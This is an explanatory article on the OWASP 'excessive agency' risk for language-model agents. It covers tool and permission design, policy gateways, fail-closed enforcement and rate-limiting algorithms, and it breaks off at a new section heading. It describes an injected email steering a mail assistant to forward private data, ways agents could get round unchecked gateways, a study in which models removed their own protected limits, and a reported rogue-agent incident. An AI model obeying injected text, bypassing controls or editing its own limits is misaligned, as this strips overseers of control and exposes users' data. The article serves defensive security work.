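# Excessive agency in language-model applications: rate limits, time windows and bounded autonomy

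## What excessive agency means in language-model applications

Excessive agency is a security weakness in software built on large language models, the systems trained on text that power chatbots and coding assistants. An application has this weakness when its model can trigger damaging actions in other systems, such as deleting files or sending mail, because developers gave the model more functions, access rights or freedom from supervision than its job requires. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of common software risks, which developers and security teams use to decide what to fix first. Excessive agency has been on OWASP's list for language-model applications since 2023 and ranks third of ten in the August 2026 edition.

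### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. It can affect other systems once a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that do things like read a mailbox, query a database or run a command on a computer. OWASP calls these tools extensions, and vendors also call them plugins or skills. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a description of each tool. The model then outputs either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a search of the mailbox for messages from a bank. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. An agent is a model that runs in this loop until it outputs a final answer or the software stops it.

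A reader can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat window, but when a language model runs as an agent, the same error can be a command that software executes a moment later. Because each result feeds the next step, an early mistake can affect every call that follows.

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The injection is direct if a user types the text, and indirect if the agent reads it while doing its job, for example in a web page or an incoming email. The writer of an indirect injection may have no access to the application. In an article by the software-security firm ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo attributes the problem to architecture, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Databases can keep the two apart by letting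 a programmer send a command with marked slots and treating whatever fills those slots as data only. Language models have no equivalent, so each defence lowers the probability of a successful injection without bringing it to zero.

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on generative AI, told ReversingLabs that the community at first expected prompt injection to be like SQL injection, which careful programming can largely prevent. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. The project's leaders therefore recommend that developers stop trying to build a model that can't be manipulated, and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when the model is manipulated.

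### The definition and its triggers

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It describes two common kinds of trigger. In the first, a badly written but innocent prompt or a weak model leads to invented output, which then results in an action. The second is prompt injection, where the hostile text may come from a malicious user, a compromised tool that the agent called earlier or, in multi-agent systems, a compromised peer agent.

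Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* concentrates on attackers who trick a model into misusing its abilities. OWASP's definition is wider and also covers failures that involve no attacker. For example, a customer-service agent might misread a request to close a support ticket as a request to close the account, and close the account. The application has excessive agency because a single misreading is enough to cause the damage.

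The definition disregards the cause of the malfunction, so it places the fault in the application's design rather than the model. A better model malfunctions less often, but when it does, the unneeded functions and access rights are still in place. In ReversingLabs's article, Dave Hayes of the authentication company FusionAuth argued for working on the design. He said nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every trick, but permissions can limit what it does afterwards, and they can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic.

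### Three root causes

OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. An application can have any one of them without the others.

Excessive functionality means that the agent can call functions its job does not need. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. An agent can also still have access to a tool that the team tried during development and replaced but never disconnected. OWASP also includes open-ended tools that fail to filter their input, such as a tool meant to run one particular shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) that will run any other. OWASP recommends narrower tools. For example, an application that has to write its output to a file should get a tool that writes files, not access to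 the shell.

A tool has excessive permissions when the systems behind it allow it to do more than its task requires. A tool connects to a database or document store under an identity, which it proves with a credential (a secret or a signed access token). OWASP describes a tool that is meant only to read data but connects under an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. Even if the tool offers no delete function, the database would execute a delete command sent under that identity, so a flaw in the tool could be enough to let one through. Shared identities can also grant too much access. A tool meant to open only the current user's documents may connect through a privileged account, which gives that user's agent access to everyone's files.

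Excessive autonomy is the absence of an independent check on high-impact actions, meaning those that are costly, hard to reverse or visible outside the organisation. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Deletion may well be part of the application's job, and its access rights may match the user's own, but the design gives nobody a chance to stop a deletion before it happens.

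Each of the three causes is excessive only relative to what the application needs, and that need is the least settled part of the concept. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the category's high rank on roughly these grounds in ReversingLabs's article. He argues that a system that can repair itself must have enough agency to make the repairs, and that limiting this agency for safety makes the system less capable and also less secure, because it can no longer find and close its own gaps. The objection hardly applies to OWASP's examples, such as a tool for reading documents that also has deletion rights, which serve no intended purpose. It is stronger for open-ended jobs such as maintaining a software system, where nobody can list in advance which functions the agent will need. A wide set of tools may be justified for those jobs, but the risk remains.

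### The mailbox assistant

OWASP illustrates the three causes with one scenario. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the tool its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing injected instructions. When the agent reads the email, the model follows those instructions and outputs two requests, first to search the inbox for sensitive information and then to forward the findings to the attacker's address. The software executes both because they are valid calls to a tool the agent has.

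Suppose the developer removes the excessive functionality by replacing the tool with one that can only read mail. The model may still output a request to send mail, but no function exists to carry it out.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the tool and restrict its credential. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited rights over an account. If the assistant connects through an OAuth session with read-only rights, the mail service itself rejects any outgoing message. This removes the excessive permissions and works even if the tool is faulty. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security-testing firm's comparison of the last two editions, describes a different permission fault in the same kind of assistant. If a tool does not run under the requesting user's rights, it could let an attacker send mail as any user.

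To limit the agent's autonomy, the developer lets it draft messages but requires the user to review each one and press "send". The assistant keeps an ability that the other two changes remove, but the protection depends on the user noticing problems in a draft.

With these changes, the injection can no longer cause a message to be forwarded, or at least not without the user's consent. The attacker's text still steers the model, however, and even with a read-only tool it could distort the summary that the user sees.

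OWASP also suggests a rate limit on the mail-sending interface, which caps the number of messages sent in a given period, but says only that this could reduce the damage. If the cap is ten messages an hour and the user notices strange entries in the sent folder after two hours, the attacker has roughly twenty messages instead of everything the agent could find. But the agent still has the sending function and permission to use it, and still no one reviews what it sends. The first forwarded message goes out just as a legitimate one would, so the cap doesn't protect a password in that message. An agent could also put many findings into a single message, which a cap on the number of messages would not prevent.

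### Prevention and damage limitation

The same distinction appears in OWASP's general advice. Its 2025 text lists eight measures that "can prevent Excessive Agency" and two others, logging and rate limiting, that will not prevent it but can limit the damage. The table lists all ten. OWASP does not pair each measure with a root cause, so the third column is inferred from what each measure changes.

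| Measure | OWASP's example or explanation | What it changes | Effect, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent as few tools as possible | No tool for fetching web addresses if the task does not need one | Functionality | Prevents |
| Trim the functions inside each tool | A mail summariser that cannot send or delete | Functionality | Prevents |
| Avoid open-ended tools | A file-writing tool in place of a shell | Functionality | Prevents |
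| Narrow the tool's permissions | Read access to the "products" table and nothing else | Permissions | Prevents |
| Act under the individual user's rights | The user logs in through OAuth with the minimum scope | Permissions | Prevents |
| Require approval of high-impact actions | The user approves each social-media post | Autonomy | Prevents |
| Check every request against policy in the downstream system | The model does not decide whether an action is allowed | Permissions | Prevents |
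| Clean inputs and outputs, and test the code | Input filtering and security scans during development | Triggers, and flaws in the tools | Prevents |
| Log and monitor tools and downstream systems | Staff find undesirable actions and respond | Time to discovery | Limits damage |
| Limit the rate of actions | Fewer undesirable actions in a given period | Pace of damage | Limits damage |

In OWASP's reasoning, rate limits depend on monitoring. A cap reduces the number of undesirable actions in a period, which gives monitoring a better chance to reveal them before the damage becomes significant. If nobody is watching, the cap only spreads the same damage over more time. Monitoring without a cap can also fail, because a fast agent may have finished before anyone reads the log.

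"Prevent" is too strong a word for some of the eight measures. Removing a function guarantees that the model cannot call it, and a database that blocks deletions will block them regardless of any injected text. Input filtering offers no such guarantee, because no known filter reliably separates instructions from data. Approval falls somewhere in between, because it depends on the attention of the person who approves.

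There is also a limit to how much a developer can restrict an agent. An agent that handles customer correspondence needs the function and permission to send mail, and requiring a person to approve every message may defeat the purpose of having the agent. Such an agent can do harm with the same abilities its job requires. Monitoring and caps have to contain the harm from actions that approval does not cover, so rate limits deserve attention even though OWASP does not count them as prevention.

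This division comes from the 2025 edition. Citadelo found that OWASP's measures against excessive agency changed little in 2026 because the root causes stayed the same.

### Neighbouring risks on the list

Improper output handling, another entry on OWASP's list, also starts with bad model output. It covers applications that fail to validate or clean that output before passing it to other components. If the mailbox assistant's summary contains program code and a web page displays it without neutralising the code, the user's browser may run it. The agent has not called a tool or exceeded its permissions, so cutting back its tools would not fix the problem. The developer has to change how the page handles the text.

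The two risks can occur in the same application. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a web-security vendor that quotes the new edition at length, notes that improper output handling now includes programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in model output. An attacker can make the model write a link with stolen data in the address, and when the program loads the link, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Even a mail assistant with a read-only tool could leak messages this way.

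Unbounded consumption is the failure to control how much computation an application uses, which an attacker can exploit to disrupt the service or run up its operator's costs. An agent with read-only access that gets stuck in a loop and reads one document all night is an example, though it does no harm to the document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises limiting this risk with quotas on the number of requests from one source in a given period. Quotas directly limit the volume of use that causes the harm. They can only limit repeated actions in cases of excessive agency, where a single permitted action can do all the harm.

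### From eighth place to third

OWASP's list for language-model applications began with version 0.5 in May 2023, followed by version 1.1 that October and the 2025 edition in November 2024, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. Excessive agency was LLM08 in the 2023 list and LLM06 in the 2025 edition, and it became LLM03 in August 2026. The number is the risk's rank in that edition, so older references can be misleading. LLM06, for example, now stands for unbounded consumption.

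Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another of ReversingLabs's interviewees, attributes the rise to a change in what organisations deploy. When the list was new, most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, the norm had become agents that have memory and file access and can carry out multi-step tasks.

OWASP also changed its ranking method, which had previously relied only on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 of the records, or 86 per cent, detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders explained that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' collective judgement,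 but that a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry when the data differed widely from that judgement.

OWASP (2026) confirmed in its press release on the new edition that it had tested the community's judgement against "thousands of real-world incidents", but did not give the exact count or the weights. Those figures come from accounts of the 2026 document and its makers. ReversingLabs attributes the incident numbers to Wilson and the weighting to the project's leaders, and Invicti and Citadelo give the same numbers.

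The vote and the incident data differed widely for some risks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defence effect", in which teams fight injection hard and so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. Excessive agency ranked high in both, and in OWASP's press release Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Invicti says the same, yet both it and Citadelo report that the vote and data fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure, in second place. It is safer to say only that neither the vote nor the data contradicts excessive agency's high rank, which therefore depends less on the choice of weights than misinformation's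 does. Excessive agency climbed three places and unbounded consumption four, so Invicti is wrong to call excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

A category's rank doesn't measure how often it causes harm, because vulnerability databases include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them. The counts also depend on how people classify cases that span two categories. When injected text leads an agent to forward private mail, for example, the trigger belongs to one category and the root cause to another.

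### The separate list for agentic applications

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list of ten risks, this one for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already discussed excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into the security of systems that plan and act. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the older list limits that list to models that serve as components inside an application, and leaves to the agentic list models that act, with tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Excessive agency is on the older list but also concerns the agentic one, because only a model with tools can have it. Its 2026 entry refers readers to the agentic list.

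Some of the agentic entries split familiar risks into separate categories. Agent goal hijack covers hidden prompts that redirect what an agent is trying to do. Tool misuse covers legitimate tools used for destructive purposes, and identity and privilege abuse covers leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The other entries in this group are unexpected code execution and supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as poisoned components that an agent picks up while running.

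Other entries describe failures that limiting one agent's tools would not prevent. Attackers can poison an agent's stored memory, so that an injection keeps affecting its behaviour long after the original conversation. They can also forge messages between agents to misdirect a whole group, and false signals can cascade through automated pipelines with growing effect. Another entry, human-agent trust exploitation, bears directly on the remedy for excessive autonomy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

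The last entry, rogue agents, covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, with an incident at the coding platform Replit as the example. OWASP's 2025 definition of excessive agency already covers such cases because it applies regardless of what caused the model's output, although it lists only error and manipulation as common triggers.

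## Where limits on an agent are enforced

Most of OWASP's measures only help if software applies them every time the agent acts. That software can be part of the tool or the downstream system, or it can be a gateway between the agent and all its tools. A gateway receives every tool call and allows it, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. It suits rate limits and budgets because it can count calls across all the tools, not just calls to one.

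### One tool call from request to execution

Suppose an agent answers customers' complaints by email and may send at most ten messages an hour. The model outputs a request that names the mail-sending tool and gives the recipient, subject and text. No email has been sent yet. The software that runs the agent passes the request to the gateway.

The gateway first establishes which agent is calling, for which user and as part of which task. It should take this from the credential that the agent's software presents, because injected text could make the model write another agent's name. It then puts the request into a standard form, because a rule that recognises one version of a request could miss others. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway from Faramesh Labs that reduces three differently written requests for the same email to identical text. One lists its fields in a different order,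 and another adds an empty field.

Next the gateway reads the policy and the current state. The policy might allow mail only to existing customers, with a limit of ten messages an hour, and the state includes the number of messages the agent has sent in the past hour. If that number is nine and two requests arrive together, both could pass unless the gateway checks and increases the count in a single step.

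Faramesh's gateway then permits the action, denies it, or defers it for a person's approval. It logs the decision before the action happens. If it did so afterwards, a crash in between could leave a sent message unrecorded and a counter one too low. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so later changes to the log are detectable.

Faramesh then issues a signed authorisation to send the message, which expires and is valid only for this request under this version of the policy. The component that carries out actions rejects any request without such an authorisation. The mail service still applies its own access rules, as OWASP recommends. The agent receives either the result or a refusal. After a refusal, the model may try another route, so refused requests are worth logging too.

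### Complete mediation and failing closed

Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the rule that every access must pass a check. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, cite Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work among the origins of such principles. Limits on an agent depend on complete mediation because the agent can get round them through a single unchecked path. If the complaints agent can also send mail through a second tool that bypasses the gateway, the cap of ten an hour applies only to the first tool.

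Fatmi argues that the component receiving a call must refuse it unless the gateway has authorised it, because calls can otherwise bypass the gateway. He tested this with a prototype on a single workstation, which blocked all 10,000 direct calls to a tool, all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old authorisation for a new action, and all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. The whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds and at most 9.61 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, so the delay is a poor reason to skip the check.

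Fatmi made these measurements on his own product, with the log on the same machine as the gateway. His reported "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. By his definition, it means that about seven in 10,000 execution attempts ran without a valid authorisation. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests he deliberately introduced in the test. But if the system had rejected those requests, they should not have lowered the figure.

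The gateway can crash, lose its connection to the counter or take too long to answer. Its designers have to decide in advance whether the waiting call is then refused (failing closed) or let through (failing open). If the gateway fails open, anyone who can disable it can remove every limit it applies. An agent stuck in a loop might do this by accident, by sending so many requests that the gateway stops responding.

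Fatmi's prototype denied or deferred all 200 requests in a test of timeouts and an emergency stop. But failing closed means an outage stops every agent behind the gateway, including those doing harmless work. An operator can run a second gateway as a backup, or let some read-only calls through during an outage, but calls that send, pay or delete should wait.

### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

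A developer can write a limit such as "send at most ten messages an hour" into the agent's instructions. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call this soft enforcement. The prompt often also states how much of the limit is left, but the model can still exceed it. Under hard enforcement, a monitor outside the model updates the agent's usage after each action and stops the agent when it reaches a limit, whatever the model outputs.

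Soft enforcement can fail without any attacker. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight, stated budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill model use. A model also has no reliable counter. It has to work out how many messages have been sent from the text in its context, which does not show messages sent by another copy of the same agent.

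Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because an attacker's text can override a limit in the prompt like any other instruction. In the June 2026 post announcing its specification for controlling agents, Microsoft calls such instructions useful but not enforceable. Ye and Tan combine these instructions with a monitor. An agent told how much of its budget remains can write shorter answers when little is left, so it may finish the task before the monitor halts it.

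Hard enforcement happens between actions and usually cannot interrupt a model call that is already running. The monitor receives the call's token count only after the call returns. The table lists the limits that Ye and Tan rate as fully or approximately enforceable. The last column is inferred from how each check works.

| Limit | Ye and Tan's rating | How the monitor applies it | What can still exceed the limit |
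|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to outside services | Full | Counts each call | Nothing, if the check comes before the call |
| Rounds of the agent's loop | Full | Counts rounds and halts | Nothing, if the check comes before the round |
| Duration | Full | Checks the elapsed time before each action | An action that is running at the deadline |
| Model tokens over several calls | Full | Stops the agent once the total reaches the threshold | The call that crosses the threshold |
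| Money | Approximate | Adds up costs and caps the length of each output | The cost of the last call, within that cap |

The total can therefore exceed the limit even when enforcement is "full". In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with a team of three research agents, the monitor halted an agent only after it had used 56,000 model tokens, 40 per cent more than its budget of 40,000. A system can avoid this by reserving, before each call, the most tokens that the call could use.

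Limits on tool calls can be exact. When the complaints agent requests its eleventh message of the hour, the gateway can refuse before the message is sent. The gateway can also enforce exact limits on any quantity that appears in the request, such as the number of recipients or the amount of a payment. It cannot do this for quantities known only during execution, such as the number of records a search returns.

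### When an agent can edit its own limits

Hard enforcement only works if the agent cannot change the limit. Some systems give agents a tool for editing their own configuration file, which may contain their limits alongside harmless settings. Hossain and Mahmud studied one such system, Dispach, in September and October 2026. They measured how often models changed their own limits while handling ordinary requests, and tested a protection they had built.

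The study used eighteen requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. In six, the user named a change to a protected setting. In another six, the user described only a goal, and changing a protected setting was the shortest way to reach it. In the other six, the user asked for legitimate changes that should succeed. The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, handled each request six times in most conditions.

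Hossain and Mahmud compared six conditions. One had no protection. Three relied on the prompt, which listed the protected settings by name, described the forbidden effects without naming any settings, or did both. In the last two, the configuration tool blocked changes to protected settings. The tool descriptions were neutral in one of these and named the protected settings in the other. They counted attempted and saved changes separately, using the tool's inputs and the file because a model's reply can be wrong about what the model did.

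The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected change. Attempts are in brackets where they differ.

| Protection | User named the change | User described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt with the names of the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt with the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt with both | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Check in the tool, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 (23 attempted) | 0 of 36 (3 attempted) |
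| Check in the tool, descriptions with the names | 0 of 36 (25 attempted) | 0 of 35 |

Without protection, the model changed its own limits in 25 of 72 cases. It had permission to change its settings, and when the user only described a goal, it did what the user literally asked by the shortest route, so these cases are not evidence that it was trying to escape control. But by complying in this way, the model can still remove a limit that someone else set for good reason.

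Each prompt stopped the requests that used its own vocabulary and had no measurable effect on the others. A developer who tests a prohibition only with requests phrased like it could therefore conclude that it works. The prompt with both texts reduced saved changes to 4 of 36, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same run. Hossain and Mahmud cite two other 2026 studies, one covering 29 models, which also found that defences in the prompt do not generalise, while external enforcement does.

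The check in the tool blocked every protected change attempted by GPT-5.6 Luna and a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The models attempted one in 65 of 167 cases. The code guarantees that such changes are blocked, but the attempts show that the check had something to stop. By contrast, an earlier test of Dispach's defence against prompt injection recorded no harmful actions from six hostile pages, but the model had not attempted any, so the test did not show whether the defence worked. The check did not noticeably interfere with legitimate changes, which succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna in 42 of 67 cases with the check and 21 of 36 without protection.

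The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Each type of request had only six wordings, and repeated runs of one wording are not independent, so Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample for each type closer to six than to 36. A fault in Dispach also put the user's message in the wrong place after the first model call of each turn. A small trial with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern with and without the check, but ran each request only once.

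The check only covers changes made through the configuration tool, so it does not protect the file if the agent can write to it another way. It is safer to store the limits where the agent has no write access. The check also refuses protected changes when the agent's owner asks for them in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message the agent is reading. The owner has to edit the file directly.

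### Two specifications for these checks

According to Microsoft, organisations that use several agent frameworks have had to rewrite the same policy for each one. OWASP's Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, both from 2026, are meant to solve this. The two share the abbreviation ACS.

The news site Forkast reports that the security company Zenity originally developed the Agent Control Standard and that the standard came under OWASP in September 2026. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where outside software can step in, and how safety policies can act through them. The version 0.1.0 documents specify the messages between the agent's software and the Guardian Agent, a separate program that makes the decisions.

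Version 0.1.0 defines sixteen hooks. A minimal implementation needs six, for the start and end of a session, an incoming message or other trigger, the request for a tool call, the tool's result and the agent's response. The Guardian Agent answers with allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The standard also requires protection against old requests being resent, and a session record in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the previous one. Optional profiles add features such as stronger signatures and an inventory of the agent's components.

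The standard does not supply the policy or prescribe how a framework must intercept an action. Much depends on the interception code, as sample connectors for three agent products show. In the project's GitHub discussion, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) reported 40 passing tests, but a reviewer then found that the connectors' messages did not match the standard. The tests had passed because the example Guardian Agent contained the same mistake. Two of the connectors also let an action proceed if they did not recognise the answer.

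The reviewer also pointed out that refusing a tool's result cannot undo what the tool has already done, so only the hooks before execution can prevent an action. Later changes by bar-capsule corrected the message format and the handling of unrecognised answers. They also made the connectors follow the standard's default when no decision arrives, which is to proceed and leave an audit record. Refusing in that case is off by default, and any deployer who relies on the standard for a rate limit should turn it on.

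Microsoft made the opposite choice in its *Agent Control Specification*, still a public preview, which returns "deny" whenever its own software fails. The specification defines eight points at which the host (the application that runs the agent) requests a decision. These include the points before and after each model call and each tool call. The possible decisions are allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, and transform, which replaces the content with an altered version, such as redacted text.

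A file called a manifest lists which policy applies at which point. Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to people outside the organisation. The manifest sets a policy to run before a tool call, and the policy checks the recipient's address. The same manifest and policy work in applications written in different programming languages.

According to the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the documentation for the core of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the software makes each policy decision, but the host has to request it and enforce it. The software keeps no memory between decisions, so the host must send everything the policy needs each time, including earlier tool calls and approvals. A deployer who wants a cap of ten messages an hour must therefore maintain the counter and include its value in each request. If the host reports three messages when the agent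 has sent thirty, the policy will allow another.

The Agent Control Standard's session record could help a Guardian Agent count the calls in one session, but a cap across several sessions or copies of an agent needs a shared counter. With either specification, the deployer also chooses the limits and makes sure that every action reaches a check.

### Permitted actions and the user's intent

A gateway can apply its policy correctly and still allow a harmful action. For example, the complaints agent might mistakenly send an existing customer another customer's order details in its seventh message of the hour. The gateway would allow the message because the recipient is valid and the hourly count is below ten.

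Fatmi explicitly leaves such cases out of Faramesh's scope. The system does not check whether the agent understood the user correctly, what a message means or how the model reached its decision. He argues that trying to enforce these would undermine the system's guarantees. One of these guarantees is that the same action under the same policy and state always gets the same decision, which a gateway could not ensure if it had to interpret the user's wishes.

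A policy can still take some context into account without judging intent. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post in Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary may be fine, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. If the host tracks the documents' labels, a policy can use them to refuse the post. This only helps if the labels are right, and it would not catch a wrong answer that contains no confidential material.

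Microsoft's specification also lets a policy use another language model as a judge. The judge might detect that a message contains the wrong customer's details, but it can also make mistakes, and the specification guarantees the same decision only if the judge gives the same output. The Agent Control Standard lets a session carry a fixed statement of intent, but something still has to decide whether each action matches it.

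*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a similar separation between the actions a model proposes and those the host authorises. It lists the "confused deputy" as one threat, where an agent uses a legitimate ability for a person or purpose that its user did not intend. The paper proposes considering context and consent when authorising an action, and says that the system offers no formal guarantee of safety.

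## Rate limits on an agent's actions

A rate limit gives an agent an allowance of actions that renews over time. It can slow harmful actions that the gateway's other rules let through, such as the complaints agent's misdirected messages. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes rate limiting among a gateway's functions. The effect of a limit such as "ten an hour" depends on how the gateway counts actions. Engineers who manage web and network traffic use four main rate-limiting algorithms, some of which can admit up to twice the stated limit in an hour.

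### Fixed counting periods

The simplest algorithm needs a single counter. The gateway divides time into counting periods, such as clock hours, and resets the counter to zero at the start of each one. If the counter is below the limit, L, when a request arrives, the gateway adds one to the counter and admits the action. Otherwise it refuses every request until the next period begins.

The weakness is at the boundary between two periods. With a limit of ten an hour, the complaints agent could send ten messages at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00, which is twenty in about a minute, although neither hour contains more than ten. Any stretch of time as long as one period overlaps at most two periods, so the algorithm can admit up to 2L actions in it. *Fixed window, sliding window, or token bucket?* (atharva, 2026), an article for the software platform Appwrite, gives the same warning.

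Some software starts the period at the first request instead of on the hour. The Python library `limits` does this, according to its documentation, *Rate Limiting Strategies*. There is still a boundary between periods, so an agent could send one message to start the period, nine at the end and ten just afterwards. Where such bursts would be a problem, the documentation suggests adding a second limit over a shorter period. If the complaints agent may also send no more than two messages a minute, it can send only four between 10:59 and 11:01.

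### Sliding logs

A sliding log admits at most L actions in any period of the chosen length, wherever that period starts, so an agent cannot exploit a window boundary. The gateway stores the time of every action it admits. When a new request arrives under an hourly limit, the gateway deletes all entries more than an hour old, counts the rest and admits the action if there are fewer than L. If L is ten, an agent that sends ten messages at 10:59 has to wait until 11:59 to send another.

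This accuracy takes memory and processing time. The web-infrastructure company Cloudflare found it too resource-intensive, especially for long periods and high limits such as 5,000 requests an hour, according to Desgats in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. The education-software company ClassDojo used a sliding log for years, until growing traffic led it to rebuild its system. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021) reports that the new version used the counter database's processor 40 times more efficiently.

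A log of an agent's messages takes little memory if the agent may send only ten an hour, because the log never holds more than ten entries. A gateway can therefore count actions exactly when their limits are low, and these tend to be the actions with the most serious consequences.

### Sliding counters

A sliding counter approximates the log with two numbers, the action counts for the current and previous counting periods. The gateway estimates how many of the previous period's actions happened less than one full period ago, assuming they were evenly spread, and adds the current count.

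In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and one more request would exceed the limit.

The estimate is too low if the earlier requests came late in their period. ClassDojo describes a case in which a client sends 100 requests at the end of one interval and the algorithm allows 25 more about 16 seconds later. With a limit of 100 a minute, the algorithm counts only 75 of the first 100 once a quarter of the new minute has passed. It keeps allowing more requests during the rest of that minute, so in the worst case it admits nearly 2L actions in a full period. Unlike with a fixed period, however, the client has to wait until almost the end of the new minute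 before it can send a second burst of the same size.

In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources in Cloudflare traffic, the rate-limiting algorithm wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003 per cent of requests, and its estimates differed from the true rate by 6 per cent on average. Three sources exceeded their limit without being blocked, all by less than 15 per cent. These figures describe web traffic and may not apply to agents, because an agent can be idle for fifty minutes and then act ten times in a row, and an attacker who controls it may time its actions deliberately.

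Cloudflare also updates its counters in the background so that counting doesn't slow down web pages. Some requests over a client's limit can therefore get through before the counters update. This is acceptable for page views, but a gateway in front of a payment tool has to finish counting before it allows the action.

### Token buckets

A token bucket holds up to b permits, called tokens, which are unrelated to a language model's tokens. The gateway adds permits at a steady rate, r, until the bucket is full. Each action uses one permit. If none is left, the gateway refuses the request.

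Suppose the complaints agent has a full bucket with b = 10 and r = 10 an hour. It can send ten messages at once and then one every six minutes. If it sends nothing for an hour, the bucket refills to its maximum of ten permits.

At the start of any period of length t, the bucket contains at most b permits, and the gateway adds at most rt more during the period, so the agent can perform at most b + rt actions in that time. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, applies the same bound to the amount of data a sender may transmit.

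In this example the bound for one hour is 10 + 10 = 20, so a developer who wants no more than ten actions in any hour has to choose smaller numbers, such as b = 2 and r = 8. Having two settings makes this possible but also makes mistakes easier. Desgats found the two settings hard to tune in the leaky bucket, a closely related algorithm whose counter rises with each request and drains over time.

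A token bucket tolerates uneven demand. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, describes a sender that normally transmits one data packet every millisecond. If one packet is half a millisecond late, a rule requiring a full millisecond between packets would also delay the next one. A token bucket lets the sender catch up without raising its average rate.

The steady refill also shortens the wait after a client has used up its allowance. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, used to apply some limits over whole weeks. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains that a subscriber could use up such a limit in moments and then wait days. With an approach based on the token bucket, the wait fell to about 1.4 days, the interval between permits when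 five are spread over a week.

The table compares the worst cases for a limit of ten actions an hour, calculated from the rules above. For the token bucket, b = 10 and r = 10 an hour.

| Algorithm | What the gateway stores | Most actions in any hour | Most actions in any six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed counting period | One counter | 20 | 70 |
| Sliding log | The time of each recent action | 10 | 60 |
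| Sliding counter | Two counters | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 70 |
| Token bucket | Permits left and time of the last refill | 20 | 70 |

### What the gateway counts, and for whom

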